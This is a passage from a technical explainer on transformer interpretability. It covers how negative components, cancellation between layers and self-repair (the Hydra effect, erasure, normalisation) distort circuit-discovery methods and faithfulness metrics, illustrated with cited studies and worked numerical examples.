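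In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the vectors from adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or pointed in similar directions. GPT-2 and Phi showed no such pattern between adjacent layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason.

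A similarity of −0.2 is large for vectors of 4,096 numbers, because 95% of random pairs would have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. The pattern also develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but it had begun to appear by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer reacts to the first by changing the size of the first layer's contribution before the second layer received it. When they doubled the contribution, the second layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the second layer wrote in a similar direction to the missing vector. This effect resembles self-repair and was strongest in the earlier layers. But they caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it doesn't normally reach and that a separate mechanism might be responsible.

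The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how the second layer responds to a small change in each direction of the stream. Among the directions that made up most of the first layer's contribution, the second layer almost completely cancelled one group and strengthened another by about half. They propose, but didn't test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the wrong ones.

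A layer can oppose the previous layer and still support the answer. Suppose the stream has only two directions, and only the first affects the answer's logit, by raising it. One layer writes (1, 3) and the next writes (1, −2). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about −0.71, yet both layers raise the answer's logit by 1. Similarly, removing "hundred" and "thousand" would help a model that needs "million". Conversely, GPT-2 small has two heads that clearly oppose the answer but doesn't show the adjacent-layer pattern. The result from Patrawala and colleagues therefore can't be used to estimate how many components have negative effects on an answer.

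### Opposing the answer

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) directly measured opposition to the predicted token in 18 models, six of which he trained himself. He divided each model into single neurons and single channels of attention heads. A channel is one of the numbers a head computes before writing to the stream. For each neuron and channel, he calculated how much it raised or lowered the predicted token's logit relative to the average token.

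The contributions against the prediction added up to a median of seven times the net contribution, so for every 1 unit of net support there were about 8 units in favour and 7 against. (The paper defines the ratio using the net contribution, though the abstract's phrase "the mass carrying" the prediction could be mistaken for all the support.) In Oskin's main model, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 small, the ratio was twenty to one, or about 21 units in favour and 20 against.

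With this much cancellation, the number of components that seem to matter depends on how one counts. Oskin ranked the 46,080 pieces of his main model by their contribution and counted how many it took to reach 90% of three different totals:

| Total | Pieces needed |
|---|---|
| Net contribution | 53 |
| All positive contributions | 11,974 |
| All contributions, ignoring sign | 23,971 |

The other pieces make large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel, so the figure of 53 doesn't mean that they contribute nothing. Oskin attributes most of this cancellation to the model carrying information between layers and keeping it organised, not to a rival circuit working against the prediction.

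To look for circuits that rule out a particular token, Oskin found pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. The losing token did not face the unusually strong opposition expected if the model chose between the two candidates by suppressing one. It still had positive net support in at least 95% of pairs, but the winner had more. Removing eight of the components that most suppressed the losing token made it the top prediction in only 8 to 26% of pairs, and Oskin reports that the same would happen for any token.

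Oskin's results don't necessarily conflict with copy suppression, where a head does lower the logit of a specific token, because the two studies divide the model differently. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels, so a head that lowers a token's logit by 1 could have channels that lower it by 5 in total and others that raise it by 4. Dividing the model more finely can only increase the measured opposition, and it can also spread one head's effect over many small pieces. Oskin's pairs also weren't chosen to include words the model was about to copy. His results are evidence against dedicated suppression as the usual way of choosing between two tokens, but they don't rule it out in the cases where McDougall and colleagues found it.

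## Why do some methods leave out negative components, and what does that cost?

Wang and colleagues found the two negative name movers because they looked for heads that moved the margin in either direction. Many automated searches miss such heads. Some rank components by signed score and keep only the top of the list. Some look for the circuit with the largest margin. Others average a component's effect over many prompts, so positive and negative effects cancel before the ranking.

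### Keeping the highest signed scores

Suppose a model has three components that don't interact. A adds 3 to the margin, B adds 2 and C subtracts 1.5, so the full margin is 3.5. A researcher who keeps every component with a score above 1 keeps A and B but drops C, whose score is −1.5. Applying the same cut-off to absolute scores would keep all three.

| Circuit | Margin | Share of full margin |
|---|---|---|
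| A, B and C | 3.5 | 100% |
| A and B | 5.0 | 143% |
| A only | 3.0 | 86% |

A and B together have a higher margin than the full model, so this circuit ranks first of the three if a higher margin counts as better. But it is the worst of the three at matching the model, because it overshoots by 43 percentage points while A alone falls short by only 14. A alone is closer because the two components it lacks, worth +2 and −1.5, nearly cancel. Something similar may explain how Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit, which had no backups and no negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's margin.

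Hanna and colleagues built their circuits by choosing edges, the connections between components, by absolute score. They note that choosing by signed score would have given better-performing circuits but discarded components that matter because they lower performance.

Absolute scores reduce this risk but don't remove it. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, GPT-2 small has to name the category a word belongs to, as in "diamonds, and other", which should continue with "gems" or "gemstones". A circuit of 2,000 edges chosen with a gradient method matched the full model's performance. Circuits chosen with the actual patching scores, which the gradient method estimates, never did. Hanna and colleagues cautioned that the gradient-based circuit might do so well because it lacks important heads that oppose the answer, but they didn't check whether those heads were missing.

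### Searching for the largest margin

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole network, which has about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and works backwards from the output. It replaces the value on one edge at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the output gets worse by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays out for good:

remove the edge if D(without the edge) − D(with the edge) < τ

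Here D is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the circuit so far. A researcher can instead measure task performance, for example with the logit difference, and the damage is then the fall in the margin. Removing C from the three-component model raises the margin by 1.5, so the damage is −1.5. This is below any positive threshold τ, so the method always removes C.

The results on the Mary and John task fit this reasoning. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference, none of their runs recovered the negative heads. With KL divergence, only runs with very small thresholds did. But such small thresholds also make ACDC keep other edges whose removal does little damage, so the circuit grows. Conmy and colleagues say that optimising a single metric makes all the methods they tested systematically miss negative components. One of these methods, Subnetwork Probing,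 works quite differently from ACDC, by training a mask that determines which parts of the network to keep.

KL divergence rises when a circuit is too confident as well as when it isn't confident enough, so it's less obvious why the negative heads were hard to recover with this measure. Conmy and colleagues don't explain it, but the order of removal may be the reason. In the three-component model, removing C first takes the margin from 3.5 to 5, away from the full model. But if B is removed first, the margin falls to 1.5, and removing C then raises it to 3, closer to the full model's 3.5. A search that only checks whether each step moves the output away from the full model would then remove C too.

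### Averaging over prompts

A component can also drop out before selection begins. Suppose component D adds 2 to the margin on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half. The table compares D with C, which subtracts 1.5 on every prompt.

| Component | Average score | Absolute value of the average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Selecting by absolute score rescues C but does nothing for D if the researcher averages first. Taking absolute values before averaging, as Kramár and colleagues do, keeps D in, but random errors in the scores then no longer cancel either, so a component with no real effect still gets a small positive score. (Cancellation can also happen inside a single gradient estimate, which is a separate problem.)

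In a circuit-finding competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), one team noticed that some edges had positive scores on some prompts and negative scores on others. The team recomputed the scores on many resampled versions of the training prompts and filtered out edges whose sign was unstable (Nikankin and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*). This procedure, called bootstrapping, takes the opposite approach to Kramár and colleagues and would discard D.

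Arad and colleagues suggest that the filter may make circuits behave more like the whole model, because it removes strong but inconsistent effects. This is useful if the sign changes are noise, but it discards a real effect if a component helps on some prompts and hurts on others, as head 10.7 does on ordinary text through copy suppression.

### Finding negative heads without measuring performance

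In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) recovered the negative name movers with a method that never measures how well the model performs. They compared ordinary Mary and John prompts with altered ones in which a third person does the giving, so that neither of the first two names is the clear answer. A head that takes part in the task should produce different output on the two kinds of prompt.

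To compare the outputs, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses each head's output into a few active features out of 200. Ten prompts were enough for training. They then reduced each output to a single code, the number of its strongest feature, and gave each head this score:

score = codes that appear only on ordinary prompts / all codes the head produces

If a head produces codes 4, 9 and 17 on ordinary prompts and codes 9 and 30 on altered ones, two of its four codes appear only on ordinary prompts, so its score is 0.5. The whole procedure usually takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small.

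This score doesn't depend on the sign of a head's effect. A head that lowers the logit of "Mary" can change its output between the two kinds of prompt as much as a head that raises it, so the score doesn't show which heads are negative. A head's output can also differ between the prompts without affecting the answer, so researchers still need to test for causal effects with ablation or a direct-effect measurement. O'Neill and Bui judged their method by its agreement with circuits that other researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits are likely to include unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

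### One score for performance and one for closeness

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different aims. One is to find components that improve performance on a task, and the other is to find every component with a measurable effect, whether it helps or hurts. Some studies select components with one aim and grade the result by the other.

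MIB therefore has two scores, both based on f, the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers. As in Hanna and colleagues' formula, f is 1 when the circuit's margin matches the full model's, and here it is 0 when the circuit does no better than the model with everything ablated. For the circuit of A and B in the first example, f is 1.43. To avoid relying on one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues calculate f for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and draw a curve through the results. With k as the fraction of edges in the circuit, the two scores are

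CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. When a circuit overshoots the model, its curve rises above 1, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders, as in these results for three methods on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean run.

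| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching on edges | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Attribution patching on edges, with integrated gradients | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Attribution patching on whole components, with integrated gradients | 0.33 | 1.87 |

The top row has the best CMD of any method tested in this setting, and the bottom row has the best CPR. Negative components may not be the only reason the two rankings differ, because the methods also differ in whether they select edges or whole components. On the Mary and John task with GPT-2 small, the two edge methods in the table both have a CMD of 0.03, but their CPRs are 1.20 and 1.85.

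Mueller and colleagues also tested a method that trains a mask to preserve the model's behaviour. It was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR. This didn't surprise them, since the training doesn't specifically select for helpful components.

A method can also do well on both CPR and CMD. Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, averaged the edge scores from four methods. In all three settings that Arad and colleagues report for this combination, it had the highest CPR, and its CMD was the best or within 0.01 of the best.

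The same circuits can't have both a CPR well above 1 and a CMD near 0. CPR is the average of a curve, and CMD is the curve's average distance from 1. The average distance can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1, so CMD is always at least |1 − CPR|, apart from rounding. On the Mary and John task with GPT-2 small, the combined method had a CPR of 2.43, which would imply a CMD of at least 1.43 for the same circuits. Its reported CMD was 0.03, so the two figures must come from different sets of circuits.

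Nikankin and colleagues say they changed their selection rule depending on the score, because CPR penalises negative edges. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for one set of circuits in each of six settings, and no CPR exceeded 1.002.

### Does the closeness score reward finding negative components?

Mueller and colleagues designed CMD to favour methods that find any strong effect, including negative ones. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can instead penalise these methods. A method that correctly identifies a strong negative component gives it a high absolute score, so it adds the component while the circuit is still small. This lowers f and worsens the method's CMD score.

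For example, if four components have effects of +3, −2.5, +2 and +2, the full margin is 4.5. One method adds the components in order of absolute size, and the other adds them in order of signed score.

| Components in the circuit | f, by absolute size | f, by signed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average f | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| Average distance from 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

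The signed ranking does better on both counts, although it adds the second-largest component by absolute value last. The absolute ranking does badly because it adds that component, the −2.5, before the two supporters that together outweigh it. The result depends on the numbers. In the first example, with +3, +2 and −1.5, the rankings tie because both add the components in the same order.

This seems to matter in practice. For CMD, Nikankin and colleagues filled a fixed proportion of the circuit with the most positive edges and chose the rest by absolute value. Adding this rule to bootstrapping improved CMD in five of six settings and left it unchanged in the sixth. They chose the proportion separately for each model and task, so the gain partly reflects tuning. Still, because favouring positive edges can improve CMD, a good CMD is weak evidence that a method has found the negative components.

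### Reproducing the model's mistakes

Average margins reveal little about individual prompts, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits give the same answers as the model, and counted the model's errors separately. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 Mary and John prompts. A "circuit" that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts while explaining none of its mistakes.

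Zhang and colleagues used mean ablation to test Wang and colleagues' circuit and three automated ones. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The 26-head circuit recovered 96% of the full model's average margin but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors. All three automated searches had aimed to match the model's full output distribution, so searching for a circuit that matches the model, rather than one that performs the task well, isn't enough to capture the model's errors.

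The 26-head circuit includes both negative heads, so missing negative heads can't explain its result. The model's errors tend to have small margins, but this doesn't fully explain the gap either. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers of similar margin, the circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. In a small model that completes Python documentation, however, one automated circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers (69.4% versus 65.6%).

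To find out what the 26-head circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add at particular token positions. Adding 63 head-and-position pairs raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of matching structure, the circuit reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors.

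Most of the 137 newly reproduced errors involved the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to". This information changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. When Zhang and colleagues inserted only the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. In another test, they replaced the object information in the added heads with that of "snack", and the extended circuit went back to choosing the right name in 107 cases.

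The negative heads are part of a second route. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the right name, so that a name mover picks it up less and a negative name mover picks it up more. Both changes favour the wrong name, and this route alone reproduced 35 of the errors. The circuit already included the negative heads but left out the early inputs that alter their behaviour. Including a negative component is therefore not enough if the circuit omits the inputs that change how it behaves.

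### Ranking circuits of the same size

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked how often this leads to the wrong choice. They used fourteen tasks, four with pretrained language models and ten with smaller models built to contain a known circuit. For each task, they compared pairs of circuits of equal size on new prompts. In thirteen tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it matched the intact model's answer more often, even when that answer was wrong. In the other task, which involves comparing years, they counted a circuit as better if it gave the correct answer more often. They then checked whether the better circuit also had the better faithfulness score, based on KL divergence.

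With resample ablation, the worse of two circuits from the same automated method scored better in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, on the four tasks with pretrained models. The loss on the new prompts was usually small, averaging 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Errors could be much more frequent and larger with zero ablation. When Geng and colleagues made small and large edits to a known circuit for comparing years, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

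The choice of metric made little difference to the misranking rate. Across the four automated methods on the pretrained-model tasks, with resample ablation, the rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for a difference in probabilities. Some disagreement between KL divergence and the test on new prompts is still expected, because KL divergence compares whole distributions and the test counts only answers. A tiny shift can change the answer when two options are nearly tied, while a larger shift elsewhere may leave it the same.

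Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion rather than to missing negative components. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit can then score well because it still works with the replacement inputs, even if another circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better.

To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows that the replaced signals can cause a misranking, but not that restoring any given signal would correct it. The measure of behaviour also relies on resample ablation, so it doesn't show how the circuit works under normal conditions.

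### When a search can ignore opposition

Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid. A researcher who wants to know which components push GPT-2 small towards "Mary" can leave out those that push the other way, and a performance score suits that question. In the first example, A and B are the only components that support the prediction.

This defence fails when the circuit is meant to explain the model's behaviour as a whole. From A and B alone, one would expect a margin of 2 after removing A, but the real margin is 0.5 because C is still there. The omission also matters in GPT-2 small, where removing both negative heads raised the margin of Wang and colleagues' circuit by more than half. A circuit without the negative heads will tend to overstate how strongly the model prefers the right name, unless other omissions compensate.

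It's hard to check that a circuit isn't missing anything important. Hanna and colleagues point out that many different circuits can be equally faithful, but one that is also complete should be relatively unique. They wanted to show that their circuits were complete but found no good way to do so. Wang and colleagues' completeness test takes a lot of computation, and it's unclear which subsets of components to remove. Comparing a circuit with one found by hand only works if the one found by hand is reliable.

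Researchers who use ablation can't entirely ignore negative components, even if they are searching only for supporting ones. Removing a name mover weakens the negative heads' suppression, which makes that name mover's score too low.

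## How much of a lost effect does the model make up for, and by what means?

A name mover writes more towards "Mary" than its ablation score suggests, because other parts of the model respond to its removal. Rushing and Nanda measure the size of such responses by comparing the change in the answer's logit with the change in what the ablated head itself writes towards the answer:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

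DE stands for the head's direct effect, and each Δ is the value after the ablation minus the value before it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the answer's logit and its replacement adds nothing, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the rest of the model didn't respond, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

| Head's direct effect | Change in logit after removal | Self-repair | Interpretation |
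|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | Partial repair |
| +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | Overcorrection |
| +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of an opposing head's removal |

A negative self-repair value can mean two things. If the head opposes the answer, removing it should raise the logit by 0.5. A rise of only 0.2 means that the rest of the model offset part of the change, and self-repair is negative only because the head's effect was. But if the head supports the answer and the logit falls by 0.8 instead of the expected 0.5, later components have done worse without the head's output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small would cause a lot of it, because the name movers depend on them.

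The formula gives only the net effect of all these responses. If some later components contribute 0.5 more after the ablation and others contribute 0.2 less because they relied on the ablated head, the result is again 0.3.

### Whole layers on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues ablated a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model one layer at a time. They replaced the entire output of an attention or MLP layer and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. Their 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and the model has to complete it ("baseball").

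For most prompts and layers, a layer's direct effect was larger than its ablation score. The researchers had expected the ablation score to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also break later layers that use its output. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers, so a layer's direct effect was a bad guide to the effect of removing it.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer's logit, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Many MLP layers lowered the answer's logit in the intact model, which they call *erasure*, and lowered it less after the ablation.

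For each prompt and ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in all later layers. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 to the answer's logit lowers that logit by about 0.6. The repair was usually incomplete. When the researchers fitted a line relating the total change in later layers to the lost direct effect, its slope was below 1 for every ablated layer after the 13th of 32.

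The fit was best at layer 23, where the line accounted for 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not its size, so a response that always restored exactly a tenth of the lost effect would score 100%. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers erasing less, while other attention layers taking over made up a larger share earlier in the network.

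The Chinchilla model developed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which counts against Wang and colleagues' suspicion that backup heads exist because of dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair puzzling because the model never faces an ablation in normal use, so the extra capacity looks like a waste of parameters. They guess that training might occasionally break a component, which would favor models that can do without it, but they didn't test this.

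### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and Rushing and Nanda thought smaller ablations might give cleaner results. They resample-ablated one attention head at a time on text from The Pile, the dataset the Pythia models were trained on. They used a million tokens for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models, and fewer for other models, such as Llama-7B. They measured the logit of the token that came next in the text, even where the model gave a different token a higher logit.

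Most heads have a large direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens, so an average over all text would mostly reflect tokens where that effect is small. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept, for each head, only the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. On these tokens, many later-layer heads showed self-repair, across model families and sizes. The repair was again incomplete on average, leaving a small but noticeable drop in the logit.

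The results for individual heads were at least as noisy as those for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for several heads in Pythia-410M. For two of these heads (22.11 and 20.6), the model appeared to make up for part of the lost effect on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For head 20.14, which has sizeable direct effects, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may make up for almost everything this head contributes. On some tokens the model overcorrected, so removing a helpful head raised the logit of the right token.

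No single percentage can summarise these results. The 70% figure from McGrath and colleagues describes the middle layers of one model on one kind of prompt, and Rushing and Nanda reject the idea that late heads share a common repair rate. Their averages also depend on the choice of tokens. When a head strongly supports a token, other components probably support it too, and Rushing and Nanda expect this agreement to increase the form of repair that comes from normalisation.

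### Repair through normalisation

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair even though no later head or MLP could compensate for their removal. In this model, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. If removing a head makes the stream shorter, the model divides by a smaller factor S′, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the output.

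With no other response, the new logit is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE). Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term is the boost to the existing logit, and the second is the head's lost contribution, slightly enlarged. Subtracting ΔDE leaves the part that counts as self-repair:

self-repair from normalisation = (S/S′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE)

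Suppose the answer's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit to 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale makes up for 38% of the loss. With a ratio of 1.06, the new logit is 10.07, higher than before the removal. A small change in scale can make up for so much because it multiplies the whole remaining logit, and one head usually contributes only a small part of the original.

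Rushing and Nanda measured how often ablating head 11.2 in Pythia-160M shortens the stream, again on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The stream got shorter (S/S′ above 1) on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They attribute this to the head's output often pointing in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so that removing it shortens the stream and an unrelated replacement doesn't restore the length. For another head in the model's last layer, zero ablation could raise the answer's logit even where the head had been supporting that answer. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation factor, although for at least one head in GPT-2 small the choice of ablation made little difference to the scale.

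A smaller divisor enlarges all the logits by the same factor (apart from a constant term), so it doesn't change their order and can't recover an answer that the model no longer ranks first. It also adds much less to a margin between two close candidates than to a single large logit. If the head contributes 0.5 to a margin of 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 restores only about 0.06.

Rushing and Nanda estimated normalisation's contribution by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers and attributing the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. They divided this remainder by the ablated head's direct effect on each of the top 2% of tokens. This ratio averaged around 30% across many layers and models.

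This 30% is a rough figure. Some of the ratios were so extreme that the plain average was useless, so Rushing and Nanda set every value below 0% to 0% and every value above 100% to 100%. If normalisation restores 50% of the effect on one token and worsens the loss by 50% on another, the true average is 0% but the capped average is 25%. Capping the high values lowers the average. Rushing and Nanda warn that, because of the capping, 30% could partly mean that normalisation more than replaces the head on 30% of tokens.

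The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe it as a share of self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 1, total self-repair is 0.5, and normalisation supplies 0.3, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 60% of the self-repair.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) checked this separately in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. On 1,000 passages of text, they subtracted each head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 small and measured the effect on the correct token, once with the normalisation factor fixed and once with it recalculated. The two results differed by an average of 49% of the size of the recalculated effect (95% confidence interval 30 to 66%).

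Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of the model in which a constant replaces each normalisation factor, and there the gap was zero. For a single head, the gap equals the self-repair from normalisation under zero ablation. But they averaged the gap's absolute size, so the 49% also includes cases where rescaling made the loss worse. That figure supports the claim that normalisation matters on ordinary text, but it doesn't show how much of normalisation's effect is repair.

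Normalisation explains only part of the compensation for the ablated name movers. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation factors throughout GPT-2 small, the backup name movers kept about 81% of their growth.

### Repair through anti-erasure

Rushing and Nanda use the term *anti-erasure* for self-repair that happens when removing one component stops a later one from offsetting part of its effect. Suppose the first component adds x to the answer's logit and the later one adds −0.7x as a result, for a total of 0.3x. Removing the first component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3x rather than x. Self-repair is −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x.

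This works only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If both responded separately to something earlier in the model, removing the first would leave the −0.7x in place and the logit would fall by the full x. Copy suppression by head 10.7 is an example of anti-erasure in an attention head.

Anti-erasure and backup behaviour can produce the same self-repair value but imply different things about the removed component. With anti-erasure, the pair contributes only 0.3x in the intact model, so the ablation score of 0.3x correctly describes what the first component adds after the later one has responded. With a backup that writes 0.7x only after the removal, the first component adds x in the intact model, so the score of 0.3x understates its contribution. McGrath and colleagues make a similar distinction with a toy model in which either erasure or a perfect backup makes the ablation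 score exactly zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) claims that compensation in general is the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

McGrath and colleagues found erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which feeds into the final MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they examined the neuron whose direct effect rose most. This neuron usually lowered the right token's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always raised that score, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have hidden the erasure inside it.

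A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 and examined the final MLP layer, which has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They also observed anecdotally that the top few neurons often accounted for nearly all of the layer's repair.

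In the four models tested, roughly 60% of the final layer's neurons changed by a negligible amount, and the other 40% had small changes in both directions that largely cancelled. When thousands of values change a little, the largest increases will stand out whatever their cause, and the top few can add up to more than the layer's net repair. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was typically an erasure neuron.

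The neurons that make up for the lost effect also vary from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each token. The most frequent neuron appeared in only 16% of the lists, so no fixed group of neurons is responsible for the repair. But 16% is still far above the roughly 0.3% expected if each list were ten neurons picked at random from 3,072. They suggest a link to suppression neurons. If so, different predictions would involve different neurons.

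Erasure also happens in ordinary runs, without ablation. Patrawala and colleagues measured opposition between adjacent layers in such runs, and its frequency varied with the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, it happened about 12 times per token for line breaks and about 8 times for the word "sustainability".

### Dividing one loss into its parts

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different forms of repair side by side on the Mary and John task. They tested six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In each model, they zero-ablated the heads that wrote most towards the right name, choosing enough of them to remove about 0.8 from the margin if nothing else responded. They then split the actual drop:

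drop in margin = D − R − B − N

D is the direct effect removed, R is the part restored by weaker copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation.

| Model | D | R | B | N | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
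| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

A negative drop means that the margin rose. The three smaller models more than made up for the loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about a third of it. Weaker suppression restored 73% of the loss in the smallest model but almost none of it in the next two, where other components made up for the loss instead.

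Normalisation restored about 15% of the loss in the smallest model and 1 to 7% in the others, well below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The measure used may explain part of the difference, because rescaling adds less to a margin of about 4, as in these models, than to a single large logit. The two studies also used different texts and different types of ablation.

B may include more than the work of backup heads. Gupta and colleagues counted only two heads per model as copy suppressors, so B also includes the effect of any other head or MLP layer that opposed the answer less after the ablation. B is also a net figure. In the largest model, all the remaining heads together restored only 0.07. Yet when Gupta and colleagues stopped 34 helpful heads from responding, by holding them at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.30. Those heads therefore do compensate, but changes elsewhere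 seem to cancel much of the benefit. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over more heads may include more opposing changes, but they leave this question to future work.

Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but keep working, without their outputs being replaced. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten important heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude version of a common method for making models smaller. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54, so the model made up for about two thirds of the loss.

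### Separating lost content from disturbance

An ablation removes what a component computed, but it also puts the model in a state that real inputs may never produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair, such as the part due to normalisation, may be a side effect of this state. The state can also cause damage beyond the loss of the component, which would make the ablation score too high.

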